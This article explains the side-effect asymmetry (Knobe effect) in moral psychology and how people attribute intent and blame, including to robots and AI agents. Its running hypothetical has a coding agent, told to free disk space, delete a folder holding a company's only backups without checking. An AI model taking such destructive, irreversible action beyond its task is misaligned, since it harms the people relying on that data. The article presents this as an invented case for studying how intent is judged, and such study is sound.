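# How people judge intent when AI agents cause harmful side effects

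## What side effects, intent and blame mean

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some steps do damage nobody asked for, and people who hear of the damage often want to know whether the agent meant it. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied the same question about human beings. One of their best-known findings is that people tend to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is harmful and unintentional when it is helpful. Researchers usually call this pattern the side-effect asymmetry or the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Applying the finding to software requires some terms from the philosophy of action, criminal law and moral psychology.

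In an invented example, a company's server is running out of disk space, and an engineer tells a coding agent to free some. The agent lists the largest folders, deletes a 400-gigabyte one, confirms that the disk has room again and reports success. The folder held the company's only backups, so when a database fails a week later, the engineer cannot restore it.

### Goal, means and side effect

The agent's goal was to free disk space, and deleting the folder was its means. The company's loss of its backups was a side effect, meaning a result of an action that is neither the agent's goal nor its means to that goal. The loss didn't help free space, because deleting the folder would have freed just as much if another machine had held a second copy of the backups.

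*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984), an essay in the philosophy of action, gives a practical way to tell means from side effects. People look for ways to bring about the means they intend, but not the side effects they only expect. A runner who intends to run a marathon believes that the race will wear down her sneakers, but she doesn't look for ways to wear them down. If she intends to reach the track by 9 a.m. so that she can race, she will work out how to get there. In the disk example, if the delete command fails for lack of permission, the agent will probably try another command, because it needs the deletion. If a copy of the backups survives elsewhere, an agent that only wanted space will leave the copy alone. If the agent searched for the copy to delete it, that would be good evidence that the loss was part of its plan.

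Moral philosophers have treated the distinction between intended harm and side effects as very important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the principle that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when causing it as a means to that end would be wrong. In the standard example, two bombers are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, and the other bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Even defenders of the principle require the harm to be in proportion to the good, so they don't excuse a harm just because it is a side effect. On plausible versions, the person must also try to keep the harm small.

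The line between a means and a side effect is hard to draw in some cases. The folder and the backups were the same files, so a critic could argue that destroying the backups was the means of freeing the space. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports no clear resolution. People's moral opinions can also affect whether they call a harm intended. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. Observers may be more willing to say the person intended the death if the diversion saved a rare wildflower than if it saved five people, although the death plays the same part in both plans.

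### Grades of fault

Nothing in the story so far settles how the agent stood towards the loss. Here are four ways of filling it in:

- The agent wanted the backups gone.
- The agent knew that the folder held the only backups, had no interest in losing them, and went ahead because the folder was large.
- The agent saw signs of risk, such as a folder name containing "nightly" and a file dated that morning, and did not check.
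- Nobody had said which folders were in scope.

Criminal law already has grades for most of this. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, has four, which apply to a result as follows.

| Grade | Test for a result | The deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" | The agent wanted the backups gone |
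| Knowingly | The person is aware that the result is "practically certain" | The agent knew what it was destroying and went ahead |
| Recklessly | The person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the result | The agent registered the signs as a warning and deleted anyway |
| Negligently | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | The signs were on the screen and the agent never registered them as a warning |

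An agent that sees signs of a risk and fails to check can therefore be reckless or negligent, depending on whether it recognized the risk. Recklessness and negligence both require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave or from the care a reasonable person would take, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

The grades apply to each element of an offence separately. An agent could delete a folder purposely, know that it contained backups, and believe that another copy existed. It would then be at most reckless about leaving the company with nothing to restore. A person who avoids checking a fact may still count as knowing it, because the *Model Penal Code* treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes otherwise. Proof of purpose also satisfies a requirement of knowledge, and proof of knowledge satisfies a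 requirement of recklessness. Where a statute names no grade, recklessness is the minimum, so whether a person ignored a risk or failed to notice it can decide whether they committed a crime.

The Code covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations, so its grades are only borrowed terms when applied to an AI agent. "Wanted" and "knew" are mentalistic description, meaning wording that attributes beliefs, desires or attitudes to an agent. Here, "knew" can mean that the agent had taken in certain information, and "wanted" can mean that its choices depended on a certain result.

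The missing instruction about folders has no row in the table because it describes the engineer's instructions and doesn't show what the agent was aiming for. An agent's scope is the set of systems, data and actions that someone has authorised it to touch. Scoping is unclear when the instructions or settings don't define that set. This can happen with any grade of fault in the agent. An agent with no stated limits might still have wanted the backups gone, or might have recognised them and carried on. It might also have had no sign that the folder mattered, in which case it may not be at fault. Vague instructions therefore don't clear the agent, and they are still a problem even if the agent ignored a warning.

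### Intending a result and causing it intentionally

The agent that knew about the backups and wanted only the space did not intend to lose them. The natural view, which Bratman calls the Simple View, is that a person must intend to do something in order to do it intentionally. On this view, the agent did not lose the backups intentionally.

Bratman argues against the Simple View with the example of an ambidextrous person playing two video games at once, aiming at one target with each hand. The player knows the machines are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. But each shot is difficult and either hit earns a reward, so trying for both is sensible. Suppose the player hits one target by skill. That hit was surely intentional, so on the Simple View the player intended it. The player was trying to hit the other target in just the same way, and so must have intended to hit that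 one too. But it is irrational to intend two things that one knows cannot both happen, and the player has done nothing irrational. Bratman concludes that acting intentionally requires intending something, though not necessarily the thing done. A marathon runner might wear down her sneakers intentionally, without intending to, if they were a family heirloom and she noticed the damage as she ran. He leaves open whether a person who is indifferent to a side effect can bring it about intentionally.

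Ordinary speakers also distinguish "intentionally" from "intention". Knobe (2004), in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, asked people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme knowing, and not caring, that it will harm the environment. In one group, 87% said that he harmed it intentionally, while in a separate group 29% said that harming it was his intention. Each group had only about 16 people. When the philosopher Hugh McCann put both questions on one questionnaire, which might have pushed people towards consistency, the gap widened, with 80% agreeing to the first and 12% to the second. Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, argue from such results that people apply "intention" according to what they believe about the agent's psychology, whereas their use of "intentionally" depends partly on whether they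 think the behaviour is bad.

The legal usage is narrower. In the *Model Penal Code*, "intentionally" means purposely, so a person who foresees a harm as practically certain but does not aim at it acts knowingly rather than intentionally. A newspaper reader and a criminal lawyer could agree on every fact about the deleted backups and still disagree about whether the deletion was "intentional".

### Cause, wrongness and blame

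The agent caused the loss in every version of the story, so the versions can differ in how wrong or blameworthy people judge it to be, but not in whether it was the cause. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychology, finds that the actions people call wrong are typically intentional. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large collection of American English, only one concerned behaviour that was arguably unintentional. Blame is a judgment that an agent is at fault, and people also blame agents for accidents. On Malle's account, people tend to ask first whether the agent caused the harm, then whether it did so intentionally. If they think it did, they consider its reasons; otherwise, they ask whether it could have prevented the harm and whether it should have. The same questions apply to the engineer, who could have listed the folders that were off limits.

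Blame also depends on luck. If two agents delete identical folders for identical reasons, but only one company has a spare copy, people may blame the other company's agent more. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which judgments of wrongness depended mainly on what a person wanted and believed, while blame and punishment also depended on the outcome. This is partly because people infer that a person was more careless when the harm is severe, but some of the effect remains after researchers account for perceived carelessness, especially for punishment. A high blame score is therefore poor evidence that people saw a bad intention.

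However, Malle also cites studies in which ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" were nearly the same, and suggests that using one kind of rating scale for every question may have obscured the differences. "Responsible" is even more ambiguous, because it can mean that someone caused a harm, had a duty, was capable of moral choice or deserves blame.

### How a vignette experiment works

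Much of the evidence on these judgments comes from vignettes, short stories in which researchers vary one or more details between groups of participants. To test the disk-space case, a researcher might tell half the participants that the deleted folder held backups and the other half that it held hidden malware. In both stories the agent knows what is in the folder and cares only about space. The researcher assigns the stories at random, so the groups should not differ systematically in anything else. If many more people in the backup group call the side effect intentional, the folder's contents explain the difference. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, used this design for the chairman, changing "harm" to "help". Participants answered yes or no to whether he did so intentionally and rated how much blame or praise he deserved from 0 to 6.

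A yes-or-no question shows what share of people gave each answer, while a rating produces a number whose meaning depends on the exact wording. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, had participants rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a farm robot "knew" its fertiliser put people's health at risk, how far they agreed that using it was wrong, and how much blame the robot deserved. They use the "knew" rating as their measure of recklessness. It captures awareness of the risk but not whether the risk was unjustifiable, which the legal definition also requires. Averages can also hide disagreement, since a mean of 4 could come from undecided participants or from two groups at opposite ends of the scale.

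Comparing ratings between groups can also be misleading. In a well-known experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, one group rated the size of the number 9 and another rated 221, and 9 came out larger. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, traced this to the 1-to-10 scale, on which about half of the people judging 9 answered "9". On a slider without numbers, people rated 221 larger than 9, but they also rated −2 larger than 2, apparently because they compared −2 with other negative numbers. So if one group gives a robot 5 out of 7 for blame and another gives a human 5, they may not be assigning equal blame, because the first group may be comparing the robot with other machines and the second may be comparing the human with other people.

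A vignette can also state that the agent knew what it was deleting, but real incidents come with no such statement. Kupfer and colleagues point out that most experiments use simplified, easily interpreted material, whereas it is often unclear what a real wrongdoer had in mind.

Observers' judgments about an agent's intent do not establish what produced its behaviour. Knobe expressed a similar reservation about his own method in 2003, writing that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" and that side effects people call intentional might still turn out to be unintentional. If nine in ten readers call the deletion of the backups intentional, that shows how readers judge the agent. Finding out why the agent deleted them requires reading the engineer's instructions and the agent's log, and perhaps running the agent again with the folder plainly labelled. Readers may see malice when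 the agent had no way of knowing what the folder was for, or accept that the deletion was a glitch when the log shows that the agent had read the label.

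## Experiments on people and companies that cause side effects

### The chairman and the lieutenant

Knobe tested two versions of a story about a company chairman on 78 people in a Manhattan park. In the harm version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a profitable new programme will also harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment," and gives the order to start. In the help version, the programme will help the environment instead. In the harm group, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of the help group said that he had helped it intentionally.

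The chairman's knowledge and indifference are the same in both versions, so if people went only by what he wanted and foresaw, the two groups should have answered alike. In 1997, Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle had concluded that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was trying to bring it about. Knobe now called that conclusion too hasty. The philosopher Alfred Mele had argued that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional, but he gave up that view in response to an early version of the paper.

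To check that the result wasn't peculiar to one story about a corporation and the environment, Knobe gave a second story to 42 people in a Manhattan park. In one version, a lieutenant orders a squad to the top of Thompson Hill. His sergeant warns him that the move will put the men in the enemy's line of fire and that some will die, and the lieutenant replies that he cares only about taking the hill. Of those who read this version, 77% said that he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire. In the other version, the same order takes the squad out of the line of fire, and 30% said that he intentionally took them out. Some readers may have seen the exposure as part of the order, because sending men onto an exposed hill is nearly the same act as exposing them to fire. This doesn't explain the difference between the groups, though, because sending men to a safe hill is just as close to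 taking them out of danger.

Across the two experiments, blame for the harm averaged 4.8 out of 6 and praise for the help averaged 1.4. People who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suggested that people might call the harm intentional more often than the help because they give more blame than praise. The correlation only weakly supports this, because it pools the harm and help groups, which differed on both measures. Díaz, Viciana and Gomila (2017), in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, later found a correlation of 0.68 among readers of the harm story alone. But people might instead blame the chairman because they think he acted intentionally, as older theories of blame hold.

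### How widely the pattern holds

In 2018 Klein and colleagues repeated the chairman experiment under a preregistered plan, with methods fixed in advance, and found a larger gap than Knobe had. Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, wrote 15 new pairs of stories and found the gap across them too, though it narrowed as participants worked through the set. The gap also appeared in one of the studies by Díaz and colleagues, in which the same 238 people read both versions and answered on a 21-point scale. The median answer was at the top of the scale for harm and at the bottom for help, so the gap can't come from two groups using the scale differently.

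Young children show a weaker version of the effect. Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, tested 54 four- and five-year-olds in German day-care centres. In one story, Anna opens a cage to play with a mouse, knowing that a bunny will come out as well. She doesn't care how this affects baby Timmy, who ends up either happy or frightened. The children more often said that Anna caused the side effect intentionally when it was bad, but only about half of their answers to the bad versions were "yes", compared with 60% to 80% in earlier studies with children. Those studies worded the good and bad versions differently. The boy in the story acted "just for himself" when the side effect was good and "anyway" when it was bad, which suggests that he considered the other child's feelings and overrode them. Rakoczy and colleagues used the same wording in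 both versions, so their smaller effect is more trustworthy.

The pattern also extends to side effects that hurt nobody directly. Hernández-Conde and Vicente (2025), in *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals*, gave the chairman story and two new ones to 99 autistic and 99 non-autistic adults. In one new story, a mayor orders street furniture to make the city look more modern, knowing it will improve or worsen the city's appearance overall. In the other, a political candidate answers the opposition with an argument, knowing it will give voters a right or wrong idea of the economy. Each participant read either the good or the bad version of each story. The table gives the percentage who called the side effect intentional.

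| Side effect | Autistic, bad outcome | Autistic, good outcome | Non-autistic, bad outcome | Non-autistic, good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 92 | 13 | 82 | 12 |
| Look of the city | 85 | 31 | 65 | 34 |
| Voters' beliefs | 87 | 53 | 74 | 26 |

Hernández-Conde and Vicente expected a larger asymmetry in the autistic group, because earlier research suggested that autistic people have more trouble separating intended results from incidental ones. The two groups hardly differed in the environment cases. They differed reliably only in the cases of the uglier city and the voters who got the right idea. Even these differences are hard to interpret, because the autistic participants were native English speakers whom the researchers recruited online, while most of the others were Spanish-speaking students and professors reading the stories in English.

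The same researchers also asked 39 other adults whether the result in each of 12 stories was a side effect or a means to an end, and 24% of the answers were wrong. For example, when a mayor diverted a river to beautify a city and heavy rain later flooded it, 23% said the flood was a means to an end. Some people who call a side effect intentional may therefore have misread the story. But misreadings could explain the whole gap only if they were far more common when the outcome is bad.

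The most serious failure to find the pattern comes from Germany. In *Evidence for the Context Dependence of the Side-Effect Effect*, Lau and Reisenzein (2016) reported four experiments with 565 German speakers. Their first stories were about a minister of education who improves the universities knowing that many applicants will lose their places, and a sniper who shoots his target knowing that the muzzle flash will give away his position. Only 30% said that the minister had intentionally deprived applicants of places, and 33% said that the sniper had intentionally revealed himself. When other participants read a translation of the chairman story, 76% called the harm intentional. In only two of the 11 stories tested did a majority call the side effect intentional. One was the chairman story, and the other was a close copy in which the head of a drug company raises a price knowing that some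 patients will no longer be able to afford the drug.

Lau and Reisenzein use a strict standard, requiring a majority of participants to call a side effect intentional. In their last experiment, which used good and bad versions of three stories, 8% to 10% of participants called the good side effects intentional, and 49% to 71% called the bad ones intentional. All three stories showed the asymmetry by Knobe's standard. For six other stories, the share of participants who called the side effect intentional did not differ reliably from a 10% baseline, but those figures came from only 45 students. Each student had also read versions in which the harm was the agent's aim or means, and the contrast may have made the plain side effects look less intentional. Even in the chairman story, only 58% of these students called the harm intentional.

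The asymmetry is therefore common. Usually, few people call a good side effect intentional, and more people call a bad one intentional. That second share depends heavily on the story, and in the German results it ranged from 18%, for a city planner, to 76%. Lau and Reisenzein suspect that readers rely on stereotypes about the agent's role, so that a profit-seeking executive gets less benefit of the doubt than a minister. If they are right, opinions of company chairmen partly explain why 82% of people in Knobe's park survey called the harm intentional.

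### Boards and companies

The chairman in the story has one mind and states his attitude aloud. An AI agent may not clearly do either, and companies offer a partial comparison. *The Group Knobe Effect* (Michael and Szigeti, 2018) replaced the chairman with a board that replies, "We don't care at all about harming the environment." On a scale from 0 to 8, 97% of participants rated the claim that the board intentionally harmed the environment above the midpoint. About 21% did so for the claim that it intentionally helped the environment.

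Participants might have been thinking of individual directors who resembled Knobe's chairman. To test this, Michael and Szigeti removed the quotation and added that every member had personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but that the interests of the company and its shareholders had prevailed. The figures were still 76% for harm and 23% for help.

In a larger experiment, 411 people learned the names of the three board members and that the board's standard protocol left no room for the members' personal views. They rated the board and its members separately. They still saw the board's harm as more intentional than its help, and the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for their ratings of the members. Learning that the members had dissented made participants rate the board's actions as slightly less intentional, but did not significantly change how much they blamed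 or praised the board.

Participants also thought that the members themselves had acted more intentionally when the programme did harm than when it helped, even members who had tried to prevent it. These ratings are hard to explain as judgments about the members' states of mind. They may instead reflect the members' place in a body that did something bad.

The last experiment in the series describes the agent that most resembles a machine. Its 206 participants read about ACME Inc., which starts a programme after "data suggested" that it would increase profits and either harm or help the environment. The story mentions no directors and quotes no one, and the decision follows from company policy and the aim of maximising profit. In the harm version, 87% rated the side effect as intentional, compared with 44% in the help version. On the scale from 0 to 8, blame for the harm averaged 7.1 and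 praise for the help averaged 4.1.

So the asymmetry doesn't depend on a stated attitude or an identifiable person. The 44% for help is much higher than Knobe's 23%, perhaps because nobody at ACME says they don't care, so readers can suppose that the company welcomed the benefit. The samples and answer scales also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Michael and Szigeti cite evidence that the public tends to see corporations as units, but a reader can still easily imagine an executive behind ACME's decision.

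### Moral judgment as part of the concept

Researchers agree about the pattern much more than about its cause. Knobe argues that "intentionally" is partly a moral word, so a competent speaker considers whether a result was good or bad before deciding whether someone brought it about intentionally. On his view, the people in the park were using the concept normally, and philosophers who defined it purely by desires and beliefs had left out its moral part.

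Knobe and the philosopher Dean Pettit later developed a more precise version, in which people compare the agent's attitude with the one they expect of anyone in that position. Most people expect a person to be at least slightly in favour of helping the environment and slightly against harming it. The chairman's complete indifference is less favourable to helping than they expect, so he doesn't seem to have been in favour of the help. It is also well short of the opposition to harming that they expect, so he seems comparatively willing to do the harm. The same state of mind can therefore make a side effect seem intentional in one story and not in the other. Hernández-Conde and Vicente describe a 2022 proposal in which Knobe puts more weight on which alternative possibilities people regard as relevant.

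Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) provide the best evidence for the idea of a default attitude. They compared several theories over a series of studies and found that shifts in the default attitude best explained people's judgments. In a final study, they changed the default experimentally, and judgments of intentionality changed as the theory predicted. This experiment is more persuasive than a correlation between blame and intent, since either could cause the other.

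One of the German results conflicts with the idea that people compare the chairman's attitude with a default. If they did, a chairman who regrets the harm should seem less willing than one who doesn't care about it. But when Lau and Reisenzein tested both versions, 82% to 85% of participants called the harm intentional when the chairman expressed regret, compared with 65% to 75% when he did not care. There were only about 20 people in each version and the difference wasn't reliable, so regret probably doesn't raise the figure, but nothing suggests that it lowers it. Studies with other stories have found otherwise, including one cited by Lau and Reisenzein in which fewer than half of participants called a side effect intentional when the agent said he felt "terrible" about increasing joblessness.

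### What breaking a norm reveals

In *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, Uttich and Lombrozo (2010) argue that breaking a norm reveals more about a person's mind than following one. A driver who stops at a red light might be careful, afraid of a fine or simply in the habit of stopping, so an observer learns much less from this than from seeing a driver go through the light. Similarly, the chairman follows a norm when he helps the environment, which reveals little about what he wants. Harming it breaks a norm and suggests that something in his mind outweighed the usual reasons against doing so. They call this the "rational scientist" view because the observer uses moral norms as evidence about a mind rather than to pass judgment.

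This explanation doesn't require a moral norm, since people also learn something from breaches of etiquette. Uttich and Lombrozo therefore separately varied whether the norm was moral or conventional, whether the agent kept or broke it, and whether the outcome was helpful or harmful. Their results favoured the norm account.

The children's study also supports this. Some of the children heard that Anna lives in Filla Land, where a funny rule either requires bunnies to run around the room or forbids it. No one suffers if the bunny gets out. The children were still more likely to say that Anna let it out intentionally when this broke the rule, and the difference was about as large as it was for frightening baby Timmy.

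Papadopoulos's doctoral dissertation, *Testing the rational scientist model of the side-effect effect*, tested the theory directly by using psychiatric diagnoses to change the norms that participants applied to the agent. A diagnosis should alter what counts as normal behaviour for that person, and so how much a breach reveals, but the results contradicted the theory's predictions.

The account is also harder to apply to the chairman story, because the chairman tells the vice-president exactly how he feels about the environment. Readers hardly need to infer his attitude from the norm he broke. The account fits the ACME case better, where readers have little to go on except the company's behaviour.

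### Costs knowingly accepted

The philosopher Edouard Machery offered an example with no moral content. A man wants the largest drink a shop sells. In one version he learns that it comes with a free commemorative cup, and in the other that it costs a dollar more than it used to. Either way, he says he doesn't care and just wants the largest drink. *The free cup and the extra dollar* (AG, 2011), a blog post that quotes Machery, reports that most people think the man paid the extra dollar intentionally but did not get the cup intentionally. Machery argues that people regard the dollar as a cost the man accepts to get something he wants, and that they see accepted costs as intentional. On this account, harming the environment is a cost the chairman accepts to make a profit, while helping it is an extra benefit, like the free cup. AG shares the intuition but suspects that, in a deeper sense,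 paying the dollar is no more intentional than getting the cup.

A later version adds that it matters whether the harm was justified. *Unjustified side effects were strongly intended* (Vonasch and Baumeister, 2017) describes three experiments with 660 participants, who saw unjustified harms as more intentional than justified ones. On this account, it is reasonable to call a harm intentional when a person had a choice and knowingly caused it for no good reason, because that person did intend it in a meaningful sense.

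The German sniper is a problem for the simpler version. In one condition he says that giving away his position is a price he is "very happy to pay". He openly accepts this side effect, yet only 35% to 43% of participants said that he revealed himself intentionally. Vonasch and Baumeister could reply that revealing himself was justified because he was covering his comrades' retreat. But Lau and Reisenzein also gave the chairman a better reason, making products cheaper and more durable instead of making money, and this did not reduce the share of participants who called the harm intentional.

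Autistic adults also seem to judge the drink and chairman stories differently. Machery and the psychologist Tiziana Zalla found that people with Asperger syndrome tended to say that paying the extra dollar for the drink was not intentional. If the chairman's harm counted as intentional only because it was an accepted cost, autistic people should call it unintentional too. In the experiment by Hernández-Conde and Vicente, however, 92% of them called the harm intentional. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison needs repeating with the same people, but it suggests that accepted costs do not fully explain how people judge the chairman.

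### The wish to blame

Another explanation is that people dislike the chairman, want to blame him, and interpret the evidence to support that blame. The psychologist Mark Alicke and the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer have defended versions of this explanation. It fits with evidence that blame depends partly on how an action turns out. Kupfer and colleagues consider Knobe's results alongside that evidence and conclude that outcomes affect how people seek and weigh information about an agent's mind.

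If the asymmetry is a bias of this kind, careful thinking should reduce it. *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* (Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 172 participants in Italy. People who described themselves as rational or open-minded thinkers rated harmful side effects as less intentional, and so did people who took longer to answer (correlations between −0.32 and −0.41). None of these measures was related to ratings of helpful side effects. Skill at solving logic puzzles did not reliably predict the ratings either, so a reflective habit may matter more than ability. The study is correlational, however, and earlier results are mixed. One team had found a weaker asymmetry among people who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection, but Ngo and colleagues could not replicate the result.

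In *The Dual Process model*, much of the same Italian team (Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent participants from thinking carefully by having them memorise patterns of dots while they judged the stories. The team expected distracted participants to rate harmful side effects as more intentional, since they would be less able to correct a first reaction. Ratings for harm did not change, but ratings for help fell from 3.3 to about 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 7. A second experiment added a six-second time limit, and the memory task again lowered the ratings for help. Zucchelli and colleagues suggest that people already judge harm intuitively, so there is no careful thinking for distraction to prevent. They may be right, but then their method cannot show whether a bias exists.

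Díaz and colleagues looked for the emotion that might drive such a bias. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion, show the usual asymmetry, and so do adolescents with psychopathic traits. But both groups still get angry, so anger could still be the cause. In the first study, people more prone to anger rated the chairman's harm as slightly less intentional. In the second, participants wrote about an event that had made them extremely angry, while a control group described a trip to the grocery shop. The asymmetry was equally large in both groups. A third study used stories with better-intentioned agents, so that ratings would have room to rise, and again found no effect of anger. Díaz and colleagues conclude that a motive to blame might still operate, but without emotion.

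The responses to the street furniture story are harder to explain, even by a cold motive to blame. Among the autistic participants, 85% said that the mayor had intentionally made the city uglier, but only 27% disagreed that he had done the right thing. At least 58% of the group therefore called the result intentional without disapproving of the decision. If they wanted to blame the mayor, they didn't show it when asked about his decision.

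### The answer options

In most of these experiments, participants can only answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, or rate their agreement on a scale. A participant who thinks he did it knowingly but without aiming to has no good answer. "No" might sound like excusing the harm as an accident, so the participant says "yes". Some philosophers of language add that people take the question to be about blame. On either explanation, people share philosophers' concept of intention, but the experiment prevents them from showing it.

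*Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2010) reports the best test. When participants could choose among several descriptions of what the agent had done, they rarely chose one in which he caused the harm intentionally. They distinguished between causing it "knowingly" and causing it "intentionally", even when the act was immoral. Four other studies in the paper found that judgments of intentionality followed what the agent wanted.

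This is a serious objection to reading 82% as a measure of how many people think the chairman meant harm, and it fits the earlier finding that far fewer people say that harming the environment was his intention. But it doesn't explain everything. Children of four and five show the asymmetry too, even though they are not yet sensitive to conversational hints in the way adults are and have little reason to worry about excusing a bunny that breaks a silly rule. The German participants also faced a yes-or-no question, and most of them answered "no" for the minister and the sniper. The format may inflate the number of people who say "yes", but something in the story must first incline them toward that answer.

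### Two mechanisms

Each explanation so far proposes a single process that makes people judge harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. Ngo and colleagues argue that one process raises ratings for harm and another lowers ratings for help. They first tested the simplest emotional theory, that people judge a side effect as more intentional the more emotion it provokes. Participants read about harmful, helpful and neutral side effects. The neutral ones provoked by far the least emotion, so the theory predicts the lowest intentionality ratings for them. But participants rated them as more intentional than the helpful ones, so something must lower the ratings for help.

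In a brain-imaging experiment, participants judged a larger set of stories, then rated their emotional reaction to each and how common they thought such behaviour was. The stronger their negative feelings, the more intentional they judged harmful side effects to be, regardless of how common they thought the behaviour was. Their ratings of helpful side effects had no relation to negative feelings, but they judged behaviour less intentional the rarer they thought it was. Activity in the amygdala, a brain region often linked to emotion, also predicted higher intentionality ratings for harm, apparently through the emotional reaction.

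Díaz and colleagues object that Ngo and colleagues measured emotion but did not manipulate it, so they cannot conclude that emotion caused the ratings. People asked how harming the environment makes them feel may also give an opinion about the harm instead of reporting a feeling. The amygdala also responds to many things, including new material. When Díaz and colleagues manipulated emotion, the judgments did not change. This is evidence against a role for anger in particular, but some other negative reaction may still be involved.

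The general idea of two processes has held up better than the proposed details. In the Italian studies, reflective thinking was related only to ratings of harm, and distraction affected only ratings of help. A single process could produce both results if harm ratings were near the top of the scale, but their averages were near 5 out of 7, so they had some room to rise.

### Whether the asymmetry is a mistake

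No explanation is generally accepted, and according to Díaz and colleagues, Knobe has acknowledged that there is probably no single explanation. It is therefore also unclear whether people are wrong to call the chairman's harm intentional. Their judgment is reasonable if moral evaluation is part of the concept of intentional action, or if breaking a norm is good evidence of a person's state of mind. It is biased if a wish to blame distorts it. If the answer options produced the result, many participants made no error about the chairman but had no way to say what they thought.

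Whether the judgment is correct also depends on how it is used, because the legal sense of "intentionally" is narrower than the everyday one. Ngo and colleagues worry that jurors might reason in a circle, inferring intent partly from how bad the result was and then treating that intent as a separate reason for a more serious verdict. Investigators of a software accident could do the same if they took the size of the damage as evidence of what the system was trying to do.

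### What the explanations predict for a machine

Suppose a planning system takes the chairman's place, calculates that a programme will increase profits and harm the environment, and starts the programme. Researchers developed the six explanations for human agents, so applying them to this case takes some extrapolation.

| Explanation | Prediction for a machine | A change that should matter |
|---|---|---|
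| Moral judgment is part of the concept | The usual gap, if people think a machine can act intentionally at all; a smaller one if they expect it to have no attitude to the environment | Describing the machine as built to protect the environment should make harm seem more intentional |
| Breaking a norm is revealing | A gap if people take the breach as evidence of the machine's priorities, but not if they take it as a malfunction | A machine that helps by breaking a rule should seem to help intentionally |
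| Accepted costs are intentional | A gap if the machine counted the harm as a cost and went ahead | Leaving the harm out of its calculation, or giving it a good reason, should lower the rating |
| The wish to blame distorts judgment | A smaller gap if people see little point in blaming a machine | Making the machine easier to resent should widen the gap |
| The answer options mislead | A gap on a yes-or-no question | Offering "knowingly" as an answer should remove most of it |
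| Two mechanisms are at work | Ratings for harm and help can change separately | A machine that provokes less emotion should get lower ratings for harm, but not necessarily higher ones for help |

Every explanation in the table is compatible with a gap of some size, so finding one with a robot would not show which explanation is right. The changes in the last column are better tests because the explanations predict different results for them. For example, leaving the environment out of the machine's calculation should affect people's judgments a great deal if they are judging the harm the machine accepted, but much less if they are reacting to the damage.

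In the experiments on companies, people judged ACME's harm to be more intentional than its help, and blamed it heavily, although the story gave it no feelings and no spokesman. So if this gap between harm and help shrinks for a machine, the lack of a stated attitude is unlikely to be the whole reason. A more plausible reason is that readers can imagine people inside a company who could have cared about the environment, but may not imagine anyone inside a machine.

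## Experiments that put a robot or AI in the same stories

### A human, an android and a humanoid

If people judge companies like human agents because they can imagine someone inside who could have cared, they might judge a robot that looks like a person the same way. *You Did That on Purpose!* (Kegel and Ghanem, 2024) compared judgments of side effects caused by a human, an android (a robot designed to look like a real person) and a humanoid robot (which has a head and arms but is plainly a machine). Participants judged bad side effects to be more intentional than good ones for the human and the android, but not for the humanoid. Kegel and Ghanem conclude that this asymmetry becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like.

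But the asymmetry also appeared with ACME, a company with no body, so it can't require a human appearance. A lifelike face and a company's staff may both suggest that there is someone who can hold an attitude.

The paper's abstract gives no ratings or sample size for this pattern, so the result for the humanoid is hard to interpret. A gap can be statistically significant for one robot and just miss significance for another even when the two gaps are nearly the same size. Showing that appearance changes the asymmetry would require comparing the gaps directly.

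Kegel and Ghanem also ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a third measurement accounts for the link between two others. For example, if people call the android's harm intentional because they want to blame it, ratings of blame should account for much of the gap in intent ratings between harm and help. The existing explanations of the asymmetry did not account for the android's gap. These explanations may not apply to robots, or the questions may have measured the proposed causes badly.

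### Stories with and without mental states

In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska (2025) report seven vignette experiments in which participants rated a human or a robot whose action had good or bad consequences. Some of the stories contained mentalistic descriptions. The researchers then removed these descriptions and clarified the question about moral responsibility. The abstract gives the direction of each result but not its size.

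| Story | Agent | Rated intent | Responsibility or praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mentalistic description | Human | Higher for bad consequences | More responsibility for bad consequences |
| With mentalistic description | Robot | No difference | More responsibility for bad consequences |
| Without it | Human | Higher for good consequences | More praise for good consequences |
| Without it | Robot | Higher for good consequences | More praise for good consequences |

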